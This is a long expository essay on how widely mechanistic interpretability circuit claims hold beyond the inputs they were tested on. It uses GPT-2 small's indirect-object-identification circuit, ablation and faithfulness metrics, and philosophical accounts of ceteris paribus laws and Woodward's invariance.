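# Scope Conditions of Mechanistic Interpretability Claims: The Inputs for Which They Hold

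## What a circuit claim says and how it is tested

Mechanistic interpretability is machine learning research that tries to explain what a trained neural network does by finding the internal parts that produce its behaviour. Much of this work studies language models, and much of it ends in a *circuit claim*, which is a claim that a small subset of the model's parts, a *circuit*, produces a particular behaviour, such as adding two numbers or choosing the right name to finish a sentence. Researchers usually also propose an algorithm that the circuit carries out. They tend to find the circuit on a narrow set of prompts, often a handful of templates filled with different words, and test it on more prompts of the same kind. It is often unclear which other inputs the claim holds for, and this matters to anyone who hopes to use the explanation to predict what the model will do with a new input.

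### The model as a graph

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. For every token position it keeps a vector (a list of numbers) that it updates layer by layer. These vectors make up the *residual stream*, and two kinds of component update them. An *attention head* moves information between positions. It compares a query vector computed at the current position with key vectors computed at the current and earlier positions, and "attends" to the positions that match best, meaning it gives them the most weight. It then adds information from them to the residual stream at the current position. An *MLP block*, a small feed-forward network, works on each position separately. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into a score, called a *logit*, for every token in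 its vocabulary. A higher logit means a higher probability.

Every component reads from the residual stream and adds its output back to it, so one can draw the whole model as a graph. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026), the nodes are attention heads and MLP blocks, and an edge joins two of them where the later one reads what the earlier one wrote. A circuit is a subgraph, and the survey *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro, 2026) reserves the word for subgraphs that are causally responsible for a behaviour. Researchers choose how finely to divide the model. Some studies treat a whole layer as one node, others a single neuron or a learned feature, and some count a head as part of the circuit only at certain token positions.

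### Indirect object identification

The standard example comes from GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. Given the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model continues with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) named this task *indirect object identification*, or IOI, because Mary is the indirect object of "gave" and John is the subject. They proposed that the model solves it with a three-step algorithm: find all the names so far (John, Mary, John), remove any name that occurs twice, and output the name that remains.

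Their circuit has 26 heads. At the second "John", three *duplicate token heads* attend back to the first "John" and write a signal that this token has occurred before, and where. Two *previous token heads* copy information about the first "John" onto the token after it, here "and". Four *induction heads*, also active at the second "John", use that information to attend to "and" and write much the same signal as the duplicate token heads. At the last token of the prompt, "to", four *S-inhibition heads* (S for subject) move the signal from the second "John" into the queries of the three *name mover heads*, which lowers their attention to either "John". The name movers therefore attend mostly to "Mary", and they copy the name they attend to into the output.

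The remaining ten heads fit the three steps less neatly. Two *negative name mover heads* attend to names as the name movers do but lower the name's logit. Wang and colleagues speculate that they help the model hedge against high-loss mistakes. Eight *backup name mover heads* take over only when the regular name movers are disabled. Disabling all three name movers reduced the model's preference for the right name by only 5%.

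Wang and colleagues found these heads by working backwards from the output. Their method, path patching, replaces one head's output along a chosen route with its output on a prompt containing three unrelated names, and measures how much the model's output changes. To test whether the name movers copy names, they passed representations of names through each head's output weights and checked whether the same name was among the five highest-scoring tokens. It was more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They also altered the signals that other heads read from the S-inhibition heads, so that either the subject's name or the position of its first occurrence was wrong. Both signals mattered, but position had more than twice the effect of the name. The model therefore excludes the repeated name largely by avoiding the position where it first occurred.

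### Ablation

None of this yet shows that the 26 heads are enough to do the task. To test that, researchers disable everything outside the circuit and see what the model still gets right. Disabling a component, called *ablation*, means replacing its output with another value, which can be chosen in several ways.

*Zero ablation* sets the output to zero. This is simple, but zero is an arbitrary choice because later components may depend on an earlier one's average output as a constant offset. Wang and colleagues found the results noisy and used *mean ablation* instead, which inserts the component's average output over a set of *reference inputs*. Their reference inputs were prompts from the same templates with three different names, like "When Alice and Peter went to the store, Susan gave a drink to". Averaging keeps information that all the reference inputs share, such as that a name should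 come next, and removes information that varies, such as which name. They averaged separately for each template so that a given position always had the same grammatical role.

*Resample ablation* replaces the component's value with the one it took on another input. Cirillo and colleagues call this interchange ablation, and "activation patching" often refers to the same operation. Its advantage is that the component only takes values it would really produce. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) points out that *mean ablation* averages the activations and then runs the model, while resampling, repeated over many inputs, runs the model each time and averages the effects. The two can give different results in a nonlinear network. The choice of reference inputs can also change which heads look necessary for IOI, as Sheng and Fu (2026) note in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*.

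### Scoring what is left

The usual measure for IOI is the *logit difference*, the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one ("Mary" minus "John" in the example). Over 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small averaged a difference of 3.56 and gave the right name the higher logit on 99.3% of them. A difference of 3.56 makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) recommends such measures because most effects of patching add up in logits, whereas probabilities exaggerate effects near a threshold and suppress them elsewhere.

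However, this measure is narrow. On the same prompts, the right name had an average probability of 49%, so roughly half of the probability went to other tokens. The logit difference compares only two names, so a circuit can score well on it without containing whatever leads the model to produce a name at all.

With the rest of the attention heads mean-ablated, the circuit of Wang and colleagues fell 0.46 short of the full model's logit difference. It reached 3.10, or 87% of 3.56. (They left the MLP blocks running throughout, so the "rest" here is other heads, not everything else in the model.) The degree to which a circuit on its own reproduces the full model's behaviour is its *faithfulness*. Later work mostly uses a version with a baseline, which Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) adopted in *MIB*, a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods:

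f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

Here m is the average logit difference, C is the circuit, G is the full model and ∅ is the "empty circuit", the model with all its components ablated. Because of the subtraction, f measures only what the circuit adds to that baseline. If the empty circuit still favoured the right name by 0.50, for example, the figures above would give f = (3.10 − 0.50) / (3.56 − 0.50) = 2.60 / 3.06, or about 0.85.

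A score of 1 means that the circuit and the full model have the same average logit difference, and a score of 0 means that the circuit does no better than the empty baseline. But f can also fall outside this range. It exceeds 1 when the circuit has a larger average logit difference than the full model, which happens when ablation removes components that reduce this difference, such as the negative name movers. It drops below 0 when the circuit does worse than the baseline, for instance because it keeps components that favour the wrong answer and loses the ones that offset them.

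Scores above 1 occur in practice. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) report scores of 1.167 and 1.486 under mean ablation for IOI circuits found by two automated search methods. The original 26 heads scored 0.956 under mean ablation but 0.644 under resample ablation, so a faithfulness score means little unless the ablation method is given with it.

If the aim is to explain the model, an f of 1.2 is as wrong as an f of 0.8. Mueller and colleagues therefore report two measures, each calculated over a series of circuit sizes. The first is the area under the faithfulness curve, which is larger for circuits that perform the task well. The second is the area between the curve and the line f = 1, which grows when f departs from 1 in either direction. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that a community competition used the same two measures.

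Faithfulness can also be high when the list of components is incomplete. Wang and colleagues built a smaller IOI circuit without any backup or negative name movers, and its logit difference came within 0.1 of the full model's, closer than the 26-head circuit had come. They detected the omission with a test of *completeness*, which removes the same heads from both the circuit and the model and checks whether the two still behave alike. The smaller circuit failed when they removed whole groups of heads, because the full model had backups and the circuit had none. The 26-head circuit passed when they removed whole groups or random sets of heads, but failed when they searched for the most damaging removals, which left circuit and model as much as 3.09 apart, or 87% of the original logit difference. The third criterion, *minimality*, requires that every component matter. For each of the 26 heads,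 they found a setting in which removing it changed the logit difference by at least 1% of the full model's value, though some heads contribute very little.

### Components, algorithm, inputs

A full circuit claim has three parts: a list of components, an algorithm, and an *input domain*, which is the set of inputs for which those components are meant to carry out that algorithm.

The tests just described mainly check the list of heads. They provide little evidence about the algorithm, since any set of heads that preserved the logit difference would score equally well, whatever steps it used. Evidence for the algorithm has to come from the copying test, the attention patterns and the doctored signals, and it is limited for some heads. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they skipped some checks on the duplicate token and induction heads for lack of time, and that they did not investigate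 how the induction heads supply a signal about position.

All of these tests depend on the input domain, even when it isn't stated. Each m in the formula is an average over some collection of prompts, so the same circuit can get a different score on a different collection. For IOI, the collection is well documented. Wang and colleagues generated their prompts from 15 templates, each in two versions that differ in which name comes first. They filled the templates from a list of 100 English first names and a hand-made list of common words for places and objects. Every name, place and object is a single token. The templates are similar in structure, since all of them introduce exactly two people, join the names with "and", repeat one name and end with the word "to".

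The claim could be about those prompts or about indirect objects in general. The abstract's phrase "how GPT-2 small performs a natural language task" suggests the broader reading, but the experiments concern the templates. Wang and colleagues did try prompts with both names repeated, and remarked that what happens there goes beyond their analysis, but they did not define in general which sentences their circuit is meant to cover. Theirs is one of the more careful papers in the field, and anyone can reproduce its prompt distribution, but it does not explain how that distribution relates to the task in the title.

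The omission is common, partly because of how researchers set up their studies. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) write in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* that tasks in circuit research "are not formally specified"; a researcher has a concept in mind, such as addition, and uses a dataset to represent it. Zhang and colleagues define a task more strictly, to include a distribution over prompts, a rule for the correct answer and a measure of success. Under that definition, an IOI task can't be defined without specifying a distribution of IOI prompts. Bayat Makou and colleagues observe that papers nonetheless refer to "the IOI circuit" in the singular, as if the model and the name of the task were enough to identify the circuit.

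An audit by Lin and Liu (2026), *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, suggests that papers disclose little about the conditions behind their claims. None of the 30 papers sampled had a section devoted to the assumptions its causal claims depend on. That count is based on titles and abstracts, so it may miss material in the full text. A closer look at ten papers, including Wang and colleagues', also found no such section, though six discussed some assumptions in passing. Lin and Liu's own list of assumptions for activation patching omits the range of inputs. It covers whether the circuit includes every causal pathway, whether patching activates dormant pathways, and whether the metric captures the right property.

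*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) argues that an ablation, taken strictly, shows only that the intervention changes the model's behaviour on the prompts evaluated. Any wider claim needs further evidence or assumptions. The narrowest reading of the IOI claim covers only prompts from the 15 templates. A broader reading covers any sentence that mentions two people and repeats one of them, and the broadest covers any sentence whose next word is an indirect object. The 87% was measured on prompts from the 15 templates.

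## Reading circuit claims as generalizations with exceptions

"GPT-2 small completes IOI prompts by suppressing the repeated name" is a fair summary of the circuit described above, but it is a generalization about a class of prompts and has exceptions. Even on the original templates, the model gave the wrong name the higher logit on 0.7% of prompts, and Wang and colleagues found it easy to write prompts on which it does much worse. When they inserted a sentence that repeats the other name, such as "Mary had a good day", before the clause in which John gives something away, the error rate rose to 23.4% and the average logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23. With an inserted sentence about John instead, the error rate was only 0.4%, so the extra length does not explain the increase.

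Many generalizations in biology, psychology and economics hold in most cases but not all. Philosophers call them *ceteris paribus* laws, after the Latin for "other things being equal", and have argued since the 1980s about what such a clause, or *hedge*, adds to a statement. Their examples are ravens, planets and prices, not neural networks, so the applications to GPT-2 small below are extrapolations. The experimental figures all come from Wang and colleagues.

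### False or empty

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ceteris Paribus Laws* (2011) includes "Lack of vitamin C causes scurvy" among its examples. The statement is not true of every case, since someone who goes without vitamin C for a week does not get scurvy, and neither does someone who dies of something else first. The natural repair, adding "unless something interferes", makes the statement impossible to refute if "something" can be anything that keeps scurvy from developing, because any patient who lacked vitamin C and didn't get scurvy would count as an exception.

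*Natural Laws and the Problem of Provisos* (Lange, 1993) poses this as a dilemma in which many statements that scientists accept as laws are either false or empty. Lange later compared the empty kind to a runner's claim that she can run a four-minute mile. After each failure she adds an exception, first for this track, then for sunny Tuesdays in March, until her listeners realize that she never committed herself to anything.

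The same can happen to the IOI claim. If it covers every prompt that mentions two people and repeats one of them, it is false, because the model gets some of those prompts wrong. If a researcher excludes the prompts with the extra "Mary" because they aren't really IOI prompts, and would exclude any other failure for the same reason, no result could count against the claim.

Interpretability researchers have reason to avoid both outcomes. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) makes falsifiability part of the definition of a mechanistic explanation, so an empty circuit claim would not qualify. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats appeal to general laws as a virtue of such explanations, and takes laws to be "for all" statements that are true, and not by accident. The IOI claim, read as a "for all" statement about sentences of that form, isn't true,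 so it would not count as a law.

### Kinds of hedge

The philosopher of science Gerhard Schurz distinguishes two meanings of "other things being equal". A *comparative* hedge requires other factors to stay the same. For example, more alcohol in a driver's blood raises the probability of an accident if everything the alcohol does not affect is held constant. An *exclusive* hedge requires other factors to be absent. Planets move in ellipses only if no force other than the sun's gravity acts on them, and holding other forces constant is not enough. Some generalizations need both hedges. Rising demand, for instance, raises prices if supply stays the same and no government fixes the price.

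Comparative claims are easier to test. A randomized experiment balances the other factors between two groups, apart from chance, so the experimenter doesn't need to know what they are. Patching experiments control these factors even better, because they run the same prompt twice and change only one head's output. "Replacing the S-inhibition heads' output lowers the logit difference, other things being equal" is a comparative claim, and Wang and colleagues supported it well. But the IOI sentence has an exclusive hedge, because it describes what the model does with whole prompts when nothing interferes. Holding the rest of a prompt fixed does not show which prompts contain something that interferes. Even for comparative claims, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, an experiment gives strong support only for the population it sampled. Here that population is the set of prompts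 the 15 templates can generate.

Exclusive hedges are *definite* if someone could list everything they exclude and *indefinite* if nobody could. "Birds can fly" is indefinite because any finite list of exceptions, such as penguins, broken wings and oil spills, would leave something out.

Whether a hedge can be spelled out in full can depend on the vocabulary available. A heated metal bar lengthens in proportion to the change in temperature, but Lange thought the exceptions to this were endless. For example, someone might be hammering on one end of the bar, or have encased it in something rigid. Earman, Roberts and Smith (2002), in *Ceteris Paribus Lost*, replied that a physicist can cover all the exceptions with one condition, that no external stress acts on the bar's boundary. They call a hedge "lazy" if the speaker could replace it with a known condition like this but hasn't bothered to.

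Something similar may be possible for circuits. The list of textual features that could disrupt the IOI circuit may be endless, including another repeated name, a nickname, a pronoun or a third person. A single condition on activations might rule out many of these cases, for instance that the signal reaching the name mover heads marks exactly one of the two names. But while a reader can check a prompt's wording without running the model, checking its activations requires running the model through much of the computation that produces its answer. The condition would therefore make the claim precise but not very useful for prediction.

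Definite hedges cause little trouble, because the claim can include the condition. The dispute is over hedges that are both exclusive and indefinite, meaning that they rule out interfering factors without fully specifying them.

### Explaining each exception

Some accounts treat a hedged claim as incomplete, and as true if some further condition would complete it. Jerry Fodor developed this idea for psychology. People generally try to get what they want, and when they don't, psychology may have no words for the reason, such as a brain lesion. Fodor therefore looked for the missing conditions in a lower-level science. A psychological state A can correspond to many different brain states. Fodor considered the proposal that "other things being equal, A leads to B" is true if each of those brain states has a *completer*, a further condition that guarantees B when combined with that brain state.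 Neither the brain state nor the completer guarantees B alone.

Stephen Schiffer objected that some brain states would probably have no completer. Fodor then allowed a brain state to lack one for the law in question, as long as it had completers for many other laws about A. Mott showed that this standard is too weak, because it makes "thirsty people eat salt" a law. The brain states involved in thirst have no completers for eating salt, but they have plenty for other laws about thirst. Silverberg therefore added that sufficiently many of the brain states must have completers for the law itself. Earman and Roberts (1999), in *Ceteris Paribus, There Is No Problem of Provisos*, think this deals with the salt example, but they share Silverberg's worry that "sufficiently many" is as vague as "ceteris paribus".

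In 1995 Paul Pietroski and Georges Rey proposed a different test, under which anyone who hedges a generalization must have an independent explanation for every exception. An explanation is independent if the factor it cites also explains something other than the exception. For example, if a patient stays healthy with no vitamin C in her recorded diet, her doctor can't just assume that she ate oranges she didn't record, but needs other evidence that she did.

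An exception to the IOI claim would be a prompt on which the model prefers the wrong name, or reaches the right one by another route. A single exception with no independent explanation would refute the claim, so supporting it requires a study of failures, which few faithfulness scores provide. Wang and colleagues did part of such a study. On the prompts with an extra "Mary", they saw the S-inhibition heads attending to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John". They observed this plausible cause of the errors directly instead of inferring it from the wrong answers. The errors on 0.7% of prompts from the ordinary templates would also need explaining.

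Earman and Roberts showed that the test is too easy to pass. The claim "other things being equal, spherical bodies conduct electricity" passes it, although being spherical has nothing to do with conducting electricity. Many spheres don't conduct, but in each case the molecular structure of the material explains why, and it also explains other properties of the material. Every exception therefore has an independent explanation, as the test requires.

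An equally bad claim about GPT-2 small is that, other things being equal, the model completes IOI prompts with whichever name came first. The templates come in both orders, so this fails on about half of the prompts. But each failure has a good explanation. The first name was the repeated one, so the model suppressed it, and the same mechanism explains much else. Every failure of every claim about the model has some explanation in its activations, because its logits are a fixed function of the prompt. Schurz proved that Pietroski and Rey's test requires little more than that events have identifiable deterministic causes, which is always true of events in a neural network.

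The obvious remedy is to require that the condition named in the claim be relevant to the outcome. Earman and Roberts doubted that anyone could define "relevant" without already relying on the idea of a law. That is less of a worry for a neural network, where researchers can test relevance by intervening. James Woodward based an account of generalizations on interventions of this kind. The order of the names makes little difference, since the model chose the right name 99.3% of the time across both orders, but changing which name is repeated changes the answer. With relevance added, Pietroski and Rey's test is sensible for circuit research, but it still doesn't limit the number of exceptions. A claim could pass even if the model failed on most prompts, provided that someone could explain every failure.

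### Doing without the hedge

Earman and Roberts think no such repair is needed, because in their view hedged laws have no place in a finished science. They object to the hedge, not to psychology or economics, because it keeps anyone from knowing what a claim predicts before it is tested. An astrologer can say that time of birth determines personality, other things being equal, and leave it to trained astrologers to judge when other things are equal.

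Lange answered this in *Who's Afraid of Ceteris-Paribus Laws?* (2002) by arguing that an open-ended qualifier can still have a definite meaning. His example was that only aristocrats became commissioned officers in the eighteenth-century British navy, unless a man had an aristocratic patron, committed fraud, showed exceptional gallantry as a common sailor, "or something like that". Readers can tell from the list what else would count. Similarly, scientists trained in a field know which disturbances to disregard, even if they never write them all down. Earman and Roberts had already considered an earlier version of this reply and objected that scientists who agree on what counts as interference might still be changing the standard, without noticing, to fit each new result.

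On this point, the sceptics have the stronger argument about circuits. Lange's reply depends on a settled practice, and circuit research has little of one. Rai and colleagues observed that tasks such as IOI have no formal specification. No shared rule determines whether a prompt with two repeated names is an IOI prompt, so a researcher can decide after seeing the result.

Earman and Roberts also set out requirements for a respectable hedged law. Scientists in the field should be unable to produce violations systematically with their own techniques. The generalization should be at least approximately true under some conditions, and those conditions should hold in most of its intended applications. The laws of thermodynamics meet these requirements. Entropy could in principle fall noticeably in a closed system, but this is extraordinarily improbable under the measure that physics supplies over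 microscopic states. Yet physicists don't hedge those laws. In economics and psychology, where hedges are common, nobody can say precisely what "most of the intended applications" means. Earman and Roberts conclude that a hedge is a sign that the work is unfinished and that a similar but better generalization may exist.

The IOI sentence does poorly by these standards. Anyone can produce violations by inserting a sentence about Mary, and nobody has stated the intended applications. The sceptics would advise replacing the IOI sentence with a statistical claim about a named population. They do this with a study of agrarian politics, which they recast as a correlation between economic relations and political activity among people living from 1948 to 1970, with other variables controlled. For GPT-2 small, the claim would be that the 26-head circuit keeps an average of 87% of the model's logit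 difference over prompts generated from the 15 templates when the other heads are mean-ablated. That claim has no exceptions, because it is about an average. A replication that got a different figure would refute it, and the only evidence it needs is a large enough sample.

The statistical claim gives no reason to expect anything of a prompt from outside the population, though most people want a circuit to support such predictions. Earman and Roberts reply that such claims can still help to explain particular events, and this seems right. The patching experiments help to explain why the model answered "Mary" on a given template prompt, but they don't justify a prediction about a newspaper article. Roberts later softened his position and defended hedged laws as vague statistical statements. Reutlinger and Unterhuber (2014), in *Thinking about Non-Universal Laws*, call this remarkable for one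 of the most valuable critics of such laws.

### Tendencies

John Stuart Mill thought that the laws of an advanced science have no exceptions. The law about falling, for example, is that heavy bodies *tend* to fall, and a rising balloon has that tendency too, even though the air pushes it up harder than gravity pulls it down. Nancy Cartwright revived the idea in the 1980s. Scientists study a cause in isolation and then use the result to explain messier situations, which in her view makes sense only if the cause has a fixed capacity that it carries from one situation to the next. Andreas Hüttemann argues that a law ascribing a disposition to a kind of system is true whenever those systems have the disposition, even if something prevents them from showing it. Such a law therefore doesn't need a hedge, as Keil also argues in *How the Ceteris Paribus Laws of Physics Lie*.

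On this reading, the IOI sentence becomes "GPT-2 small has a tendency to suppress repeated names". A wrong answer is not an exception to this tendency, and the prompts with an extra "Mary" even support the claim. Both names occur twice in those prompts, so the model should suppress both and the gap between them should shrink, as it did. An input would refute the claim if the S-inhibition heads detected a repeated name but didn't reduce attention to it, with nothing else interfering. The claim needs evidence that the same heads make the same contribution on many different kinds of input, which one set of templates can't provide.

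Earman and Roberts object that a tendency may be present without being strong enough to matter, in which case it is unclear how citing the tendency explains what happened. Defenders answer that the explanation also needs a law of composition, which gives the joint result of several tendencies. Physics has such a law for forces, which add as vectors.

Transformers also seem to have a rule for combining contributions, since every component adds its output to the residual stream. But components respond to one another. For example, the backup name mover heads change what they do when researchers disable the regular ones. By contrast, the gravitational pull between two bodies does not increase when someone removes their electric charge. So a head's contribution measured in one setting may not carry over to another, although Cartwright's argument requires it to.

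In *All Else Being Equal*, Lipton raises a further difficulty, which he calls the problem of content. To ascribe a disposition, one has to state what triggers it, and the triggering conditions are the ones the hedge left unstated. GPT-2 small might tend to suppress any repeated token, or only repeated names, or only names that occur as the subject of a later clause. These claims cover different inputs, and the word "tendency" does not specify which one is meant.

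### What normally happens

Other philosophers take the hedge to mean "normally", as in "birds can normally fly" or "turning the key normally starts the car". For Schurz, a *normic* law of this kind implies that most As are Bs, so P(B | A), the objective probability of B given A, is high. He argues from evolution that organisms survive by regulating themselves, and would have died out if their regulating mechanisms failed most of the time. He means the argument to apply to the products of cultural evolution as well.

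Not everyone accepts that "normally" implies "mostly". The generalization that sperm fertilize eggs suggests why, since hardly any ever do. Strevens (2012) uses this example for another purpose in *Ceteris Paribus Hedges*. A defender of Schurz could answer that his argument concerns states an organism must be in most of the time to survive, and that no animal needs most of its sperm to succeed.

Applied to circuits, this reading has a practical advantage, which is that it tolerates exceptions while limiting their number. A wrong answer on one prompt is an ordinary exception. The claim is refuted if such prompts are common. But "common" means nothing until someone says how the prompts are drawn. Suppose that a fraction q of all IOI prompts repeat both names, that the model is right on 76.6% of those, and that it is right on 99.3% of the others. Its overall success rate is then

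P(right name | IOI prompt) = 0.993(1 − q) + 0.766q = 0.993 − 0.227q

This comes to 97% if one prompt in ten repeats both names and 88% if half of them do. Someone who requires at least 90% to say "normally" would accept the claim if q is below about 0.41. Only the distribution changes between these cases, not the model or its behaviour on each prompt, so a normic claim is indefinite without a stated distribution. The calculation also covers only whether the model picks the right name. The claim is also that the model does so *by suppressing the repeated name*, and to estimate how often that is true, researchers would have to check the mechanism on individual prompts from the same distribution.

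Schurz's evolutionary argument might suggest using the distribution of the model's training text. Training adjusts a model to do well on that text, which gives some reason to expect reliable behaviour on sentences that occur often in it, but no comparable reason for sentences that hardly ever do. The IOI templates are not a sample of GPT-2's training text.

Wolfgang Spohn explains normality without frequencies or probabilities. He sorts possible situations by how surprising they would be to a rational person, using a *ranking function* that assigns each one a whole number. The most normal situations have rank 0, exceptions to normal conditions have rank 1, exceptions to those exceptions have rank 2, and so on. A law holds normally if it holds in every situation of rank 0. Hooke's law, that a spring stretches in proportion to the force on it, holds for well-made springs handled with the usual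 care, and physicists relied on it long before they could state all the conditions. For IOI, a researcher might give rank 0 to prompts that repeat one name and rank 1 to prompts that repeat both. Only an error at rank 0 would then refute the claim. Two researchers who find different prompts surprising would mean different things by the same claim, so researchers have to choose the ranking before they see the results and make it public.

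Under both versions of normality, researchers assembling a circuit cannot chain generalizations as they would strict laws. If all As are Bs and all Bs are Ds, then all As are Ds, but the inference is invalid when "all" is weakened to "normally". Penguins are birds, and birds normally fly, but penguins don't. Wang and colleagues partly validated their duplicate token heads on sequences of random tokens, where the heads attended to the earlier copy of a repeated token. IOI prompts also contain repeated tokens, but to show that the heads do the same there, Wang and colleagues needed the attention patterns from IOI prompts, which they also examined. A valid inference requires each step to hold on the inputs that the conclusion is about. The failure rates then add up at most. For example, if the first step fails on 2% of IOI prompts, and the second fails on 3% of the IOI prompts where the first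 succeeds, the chain fails on no more than 5%.

### The conditions a mechanism needs

Strevens ties the hedge to a particular mechanism. When scientists say that ravens are black, other things being equal, they have in mind whatever natural process colours ravens, even if they know nothing about how it works. Strevens calls this process the *target mechanism*. The hedge limits the claim to cases in which everything the mechanism needs is in place, nothing interferes with it, and nothing later undoes its effect. These conditions depend on what the mechanism is really like, so scientists can make the claim without yet knowing exactly what the conditions are.

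He imagines biologists who find a population of grey ravens and conclude that not all ravens are black. Decades later, they discover that an industrial pollutant had blocked the birds' pigment. He argues that they would then stop treating the grey ravens as a refutation and decide that those birds had never been relevant to the claim. Astronomers have done something close to this with Cepheids, stars whose brightness rises and falls in cycles that are longer for brighter stars. When they found similar stars that broke this rule and learned that a different mechanism made those stars vary, they classed them as a different kind of star.

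On Strevens's account, the hedge differs from the runner's excuses because it protects the claim only from cases that the mechanism did not cause. If the natural colouring process had turned out to make ravens grey, the claim would have been false. His account also needs a way to pick out a mechanism that nobody understands yet. Henrietta Leavitt, for example, started with a group of Cepheids in the Small Magellanic Cloud, and her claim was about whatever made those stars vary. Two stars share a mechanism if the same explanation accounts for both, leaving aside details that make no difference to it.

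The template prompts could serve the same purpose as Leavitt's stars, so that the IOI sentence would be about whatever mechanism leads GPT-2 small to the right name on them. A prompt that lacks something the mechanism needs would then be outside the claim and not an exception to it. For example, a prompt that refers back to John as "he" has no repeated name to detect. The claim would be refuted if the mechanism behind the template prompts turned out not to involve suppression, or if it ran undisturbed on some prompt and produced the wrong name. Supporting the claim would again take evidence about individual prompts, but that evidence would have to show that the same mechanism is at work, which a high success rate alone would not do.

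Prompts that repeat both names are a hard case for this reading. The circuit seems to be doing what it always does, detecting repeated names and suppressing them, which leads to errors when two names are repeated. If so, the mechanism itself produces the errors, and they count against the claim that it completes such prompts correctly but not against the claim that it suppresses repeated names. Alternatively, one could treat the extra "Mary" as outside interference, like the pollutant. Deciding between these descriptions would require a better account of what the heads do on these prompts than anyone had when the circuit was published.

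Defining the input domain by the mechanism also risks circularity. Suppose a researcher defines the domain as all prompts on which the IOI mechanism runs. The claim that the model handles these prompts by suppressing the repeated name is then true by definition, because any prompt it handles differently is outside the domain. Strevens discusses a similar case, in which psychiatrists might hold that people with paranoid schizophrenia hear voices, and identify the target mechanism as whatever causes those patients to hear voices. If there is such a mechanism, the claim can't be false. Strevens replies that the claim is not trivial, because there may be no such mechanism, in which case the claim is about nothing. Victorian doctors' claims about "hysteria" failed in this way, since the symptoms they grouped together had many unrelated causes.

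The reply works, but it reduces a circuit claim to the claim that some mechanism of this kind exists, which would not help anyone decide whether a new prompt falls under it. To avoid this circularity, researchers need a test for the mechanism that they fix in advance and that does not depend on whether the model's answer is correct. For example, they might require that patching the S-inhibition heads change the attention to the repeated name by at least a stated amount. They could then run the test on new prompts and measure how often the model correctly completes the ones that pass, which could support or undermine the claim.

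Such a test assumes that the template prompts share a single mechanism, and they might not. In Strevens's example, doctors who said that diabetes raises blood sugar were describing two diseases, one in which the body cannot make insulin and one in which its cells respond poorly to insulin. He suggests that a claim like this can still be useful, for instance if one restricts it to conditions in which both mechanisms would work. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), it is hard to tell whether a computation found in a model is enough to produce the behaviour or is one of several mechanisms that produce it together. Researchers also use "mechanism" and "circuit" for different quantities, as Joshi and colleagues note, so two groups could agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether two prompts share a mechanism.

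### How often and by what means

Reutlinger and Unterhuber argue that no single account fits every generalization with exceptions, because generalizations fall short of universality in different ways. Some are statistical, some describe idealized cases, and others depend on background conditions. The IOI sentence falls short in two ways because it combines a claim about how often the model gets the right name with a claim about how it does so. Schurz's reading suits the frequency claim and requires a stated distribution of prompts, while Strevens's suits the mechanism claim and requires a test for the mechanism that does not use the answer.

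Researchers should report the model's success rate separately from whether the mechanism still operates. On the prompts with the extra "Mary", the success rate drops from 99.3% to 76.6%, but the model still appears to suppress repeated names. A single score would show only that something had gone wrong.

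## Woodward's account of generalizations that hold over a limited range

The accounts of hedges above concern how a generalization can be true and still have exceptions. The philosopher James Woodward asks instead what a generalization needs in order to explain anything. In *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences* (2000), he argues that it needn't be a law and may have exceptions, but it must be *invariant*, meaning that it would continue to hold under at least some changes to the factors it mentions. Invariance comes in degrees, so a generalization with a narrow range can still explain something, though less than one with a wider range. If he is right, a circuit claim that holds only for prompts from 15 templates could still explain what the model does on those prompts.

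### Interventions

Woodward holds that explaining an outcome means showing how it would have been different if its causes had been different. The ideal gas law explains why heating a sealed container raised the pressure inside, because the law also gives the pressure at other temperatures and volumes. The generalization "men who take birth control pills don't get pregnant" has no exceptions, but it doesn't explain why Mr. Jones, who takes the pills, isn't pregnant, because he wouldn't be pregnant without them either.

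The changes that matter are *interventions*, which are idealized experiments. Suppose that a generalization relates a cause X to an outcome Y. Woodward's four conditions, slightly simplified, are:

1. The intervention changes X, and nothing else is responsible for that change.
2. According to the generalization, this change in X should change Y.
3. The intervention affects Y only through X.
4. The intervention is not correlated with other causes of Y, apart from those that are part of the chain from the intervention through X to Y.

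Woodward's main example is a barometer. Falling air pressure causes both a low reading and a storm, so low readings are followed by storms. Lowering the air pressure can't show whether the reading causes the storm, because it affects the storm directly and so violates the third condition. But an experimenter could let a random number generator choose between a high and a low reading, move the needle there, and nail it in place. The correlation between readings and storms would then disappear, so the reading doesn't explain the storm, however well it predicts one when nobody interferes.

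Every true generalization survives some changes in background conditions, so surviving such changes isn't enough. Woodward's example is "All the coins in Bill Clinton's pocket on January 8, 1999 are dimes". This would still be true if Mars were in a different place, but putting a penny into the pocket wouldn't turn it into a dime.

Patching a single head's output meets the four conditions easily, but edits to a prompt are harder to interpret. In "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", changing the second "John" to "Mary" changes the right answer from "Mary" to "John", and GPT-2 small nearly always changes its answer to match. But the edit changes which name is repeated, which name is the subject of the last clause, and which name came most recently. These three properties occur together on every template prompt, as low air pressure and low barometer readings do, so the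 model's answers on the templates can't show which of the three it relies on.

The prompts with an extra sentence about Mary partly separate the effect of repetition from the effects of subject position and recency. "John" is still the subject of the last clause and the most recent name, but both names are now repeated. Wang and colleagues found that the extra "Mary" cut the average logit difference by about two-thirds, which the added length does not explain. The extra name should have mattered little if the model relied only on the subject or on the most recent name, so repetition matters. But the correct name still had the higher logit on average, which suggests that repetition isn't the only factor.

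### The size of the range

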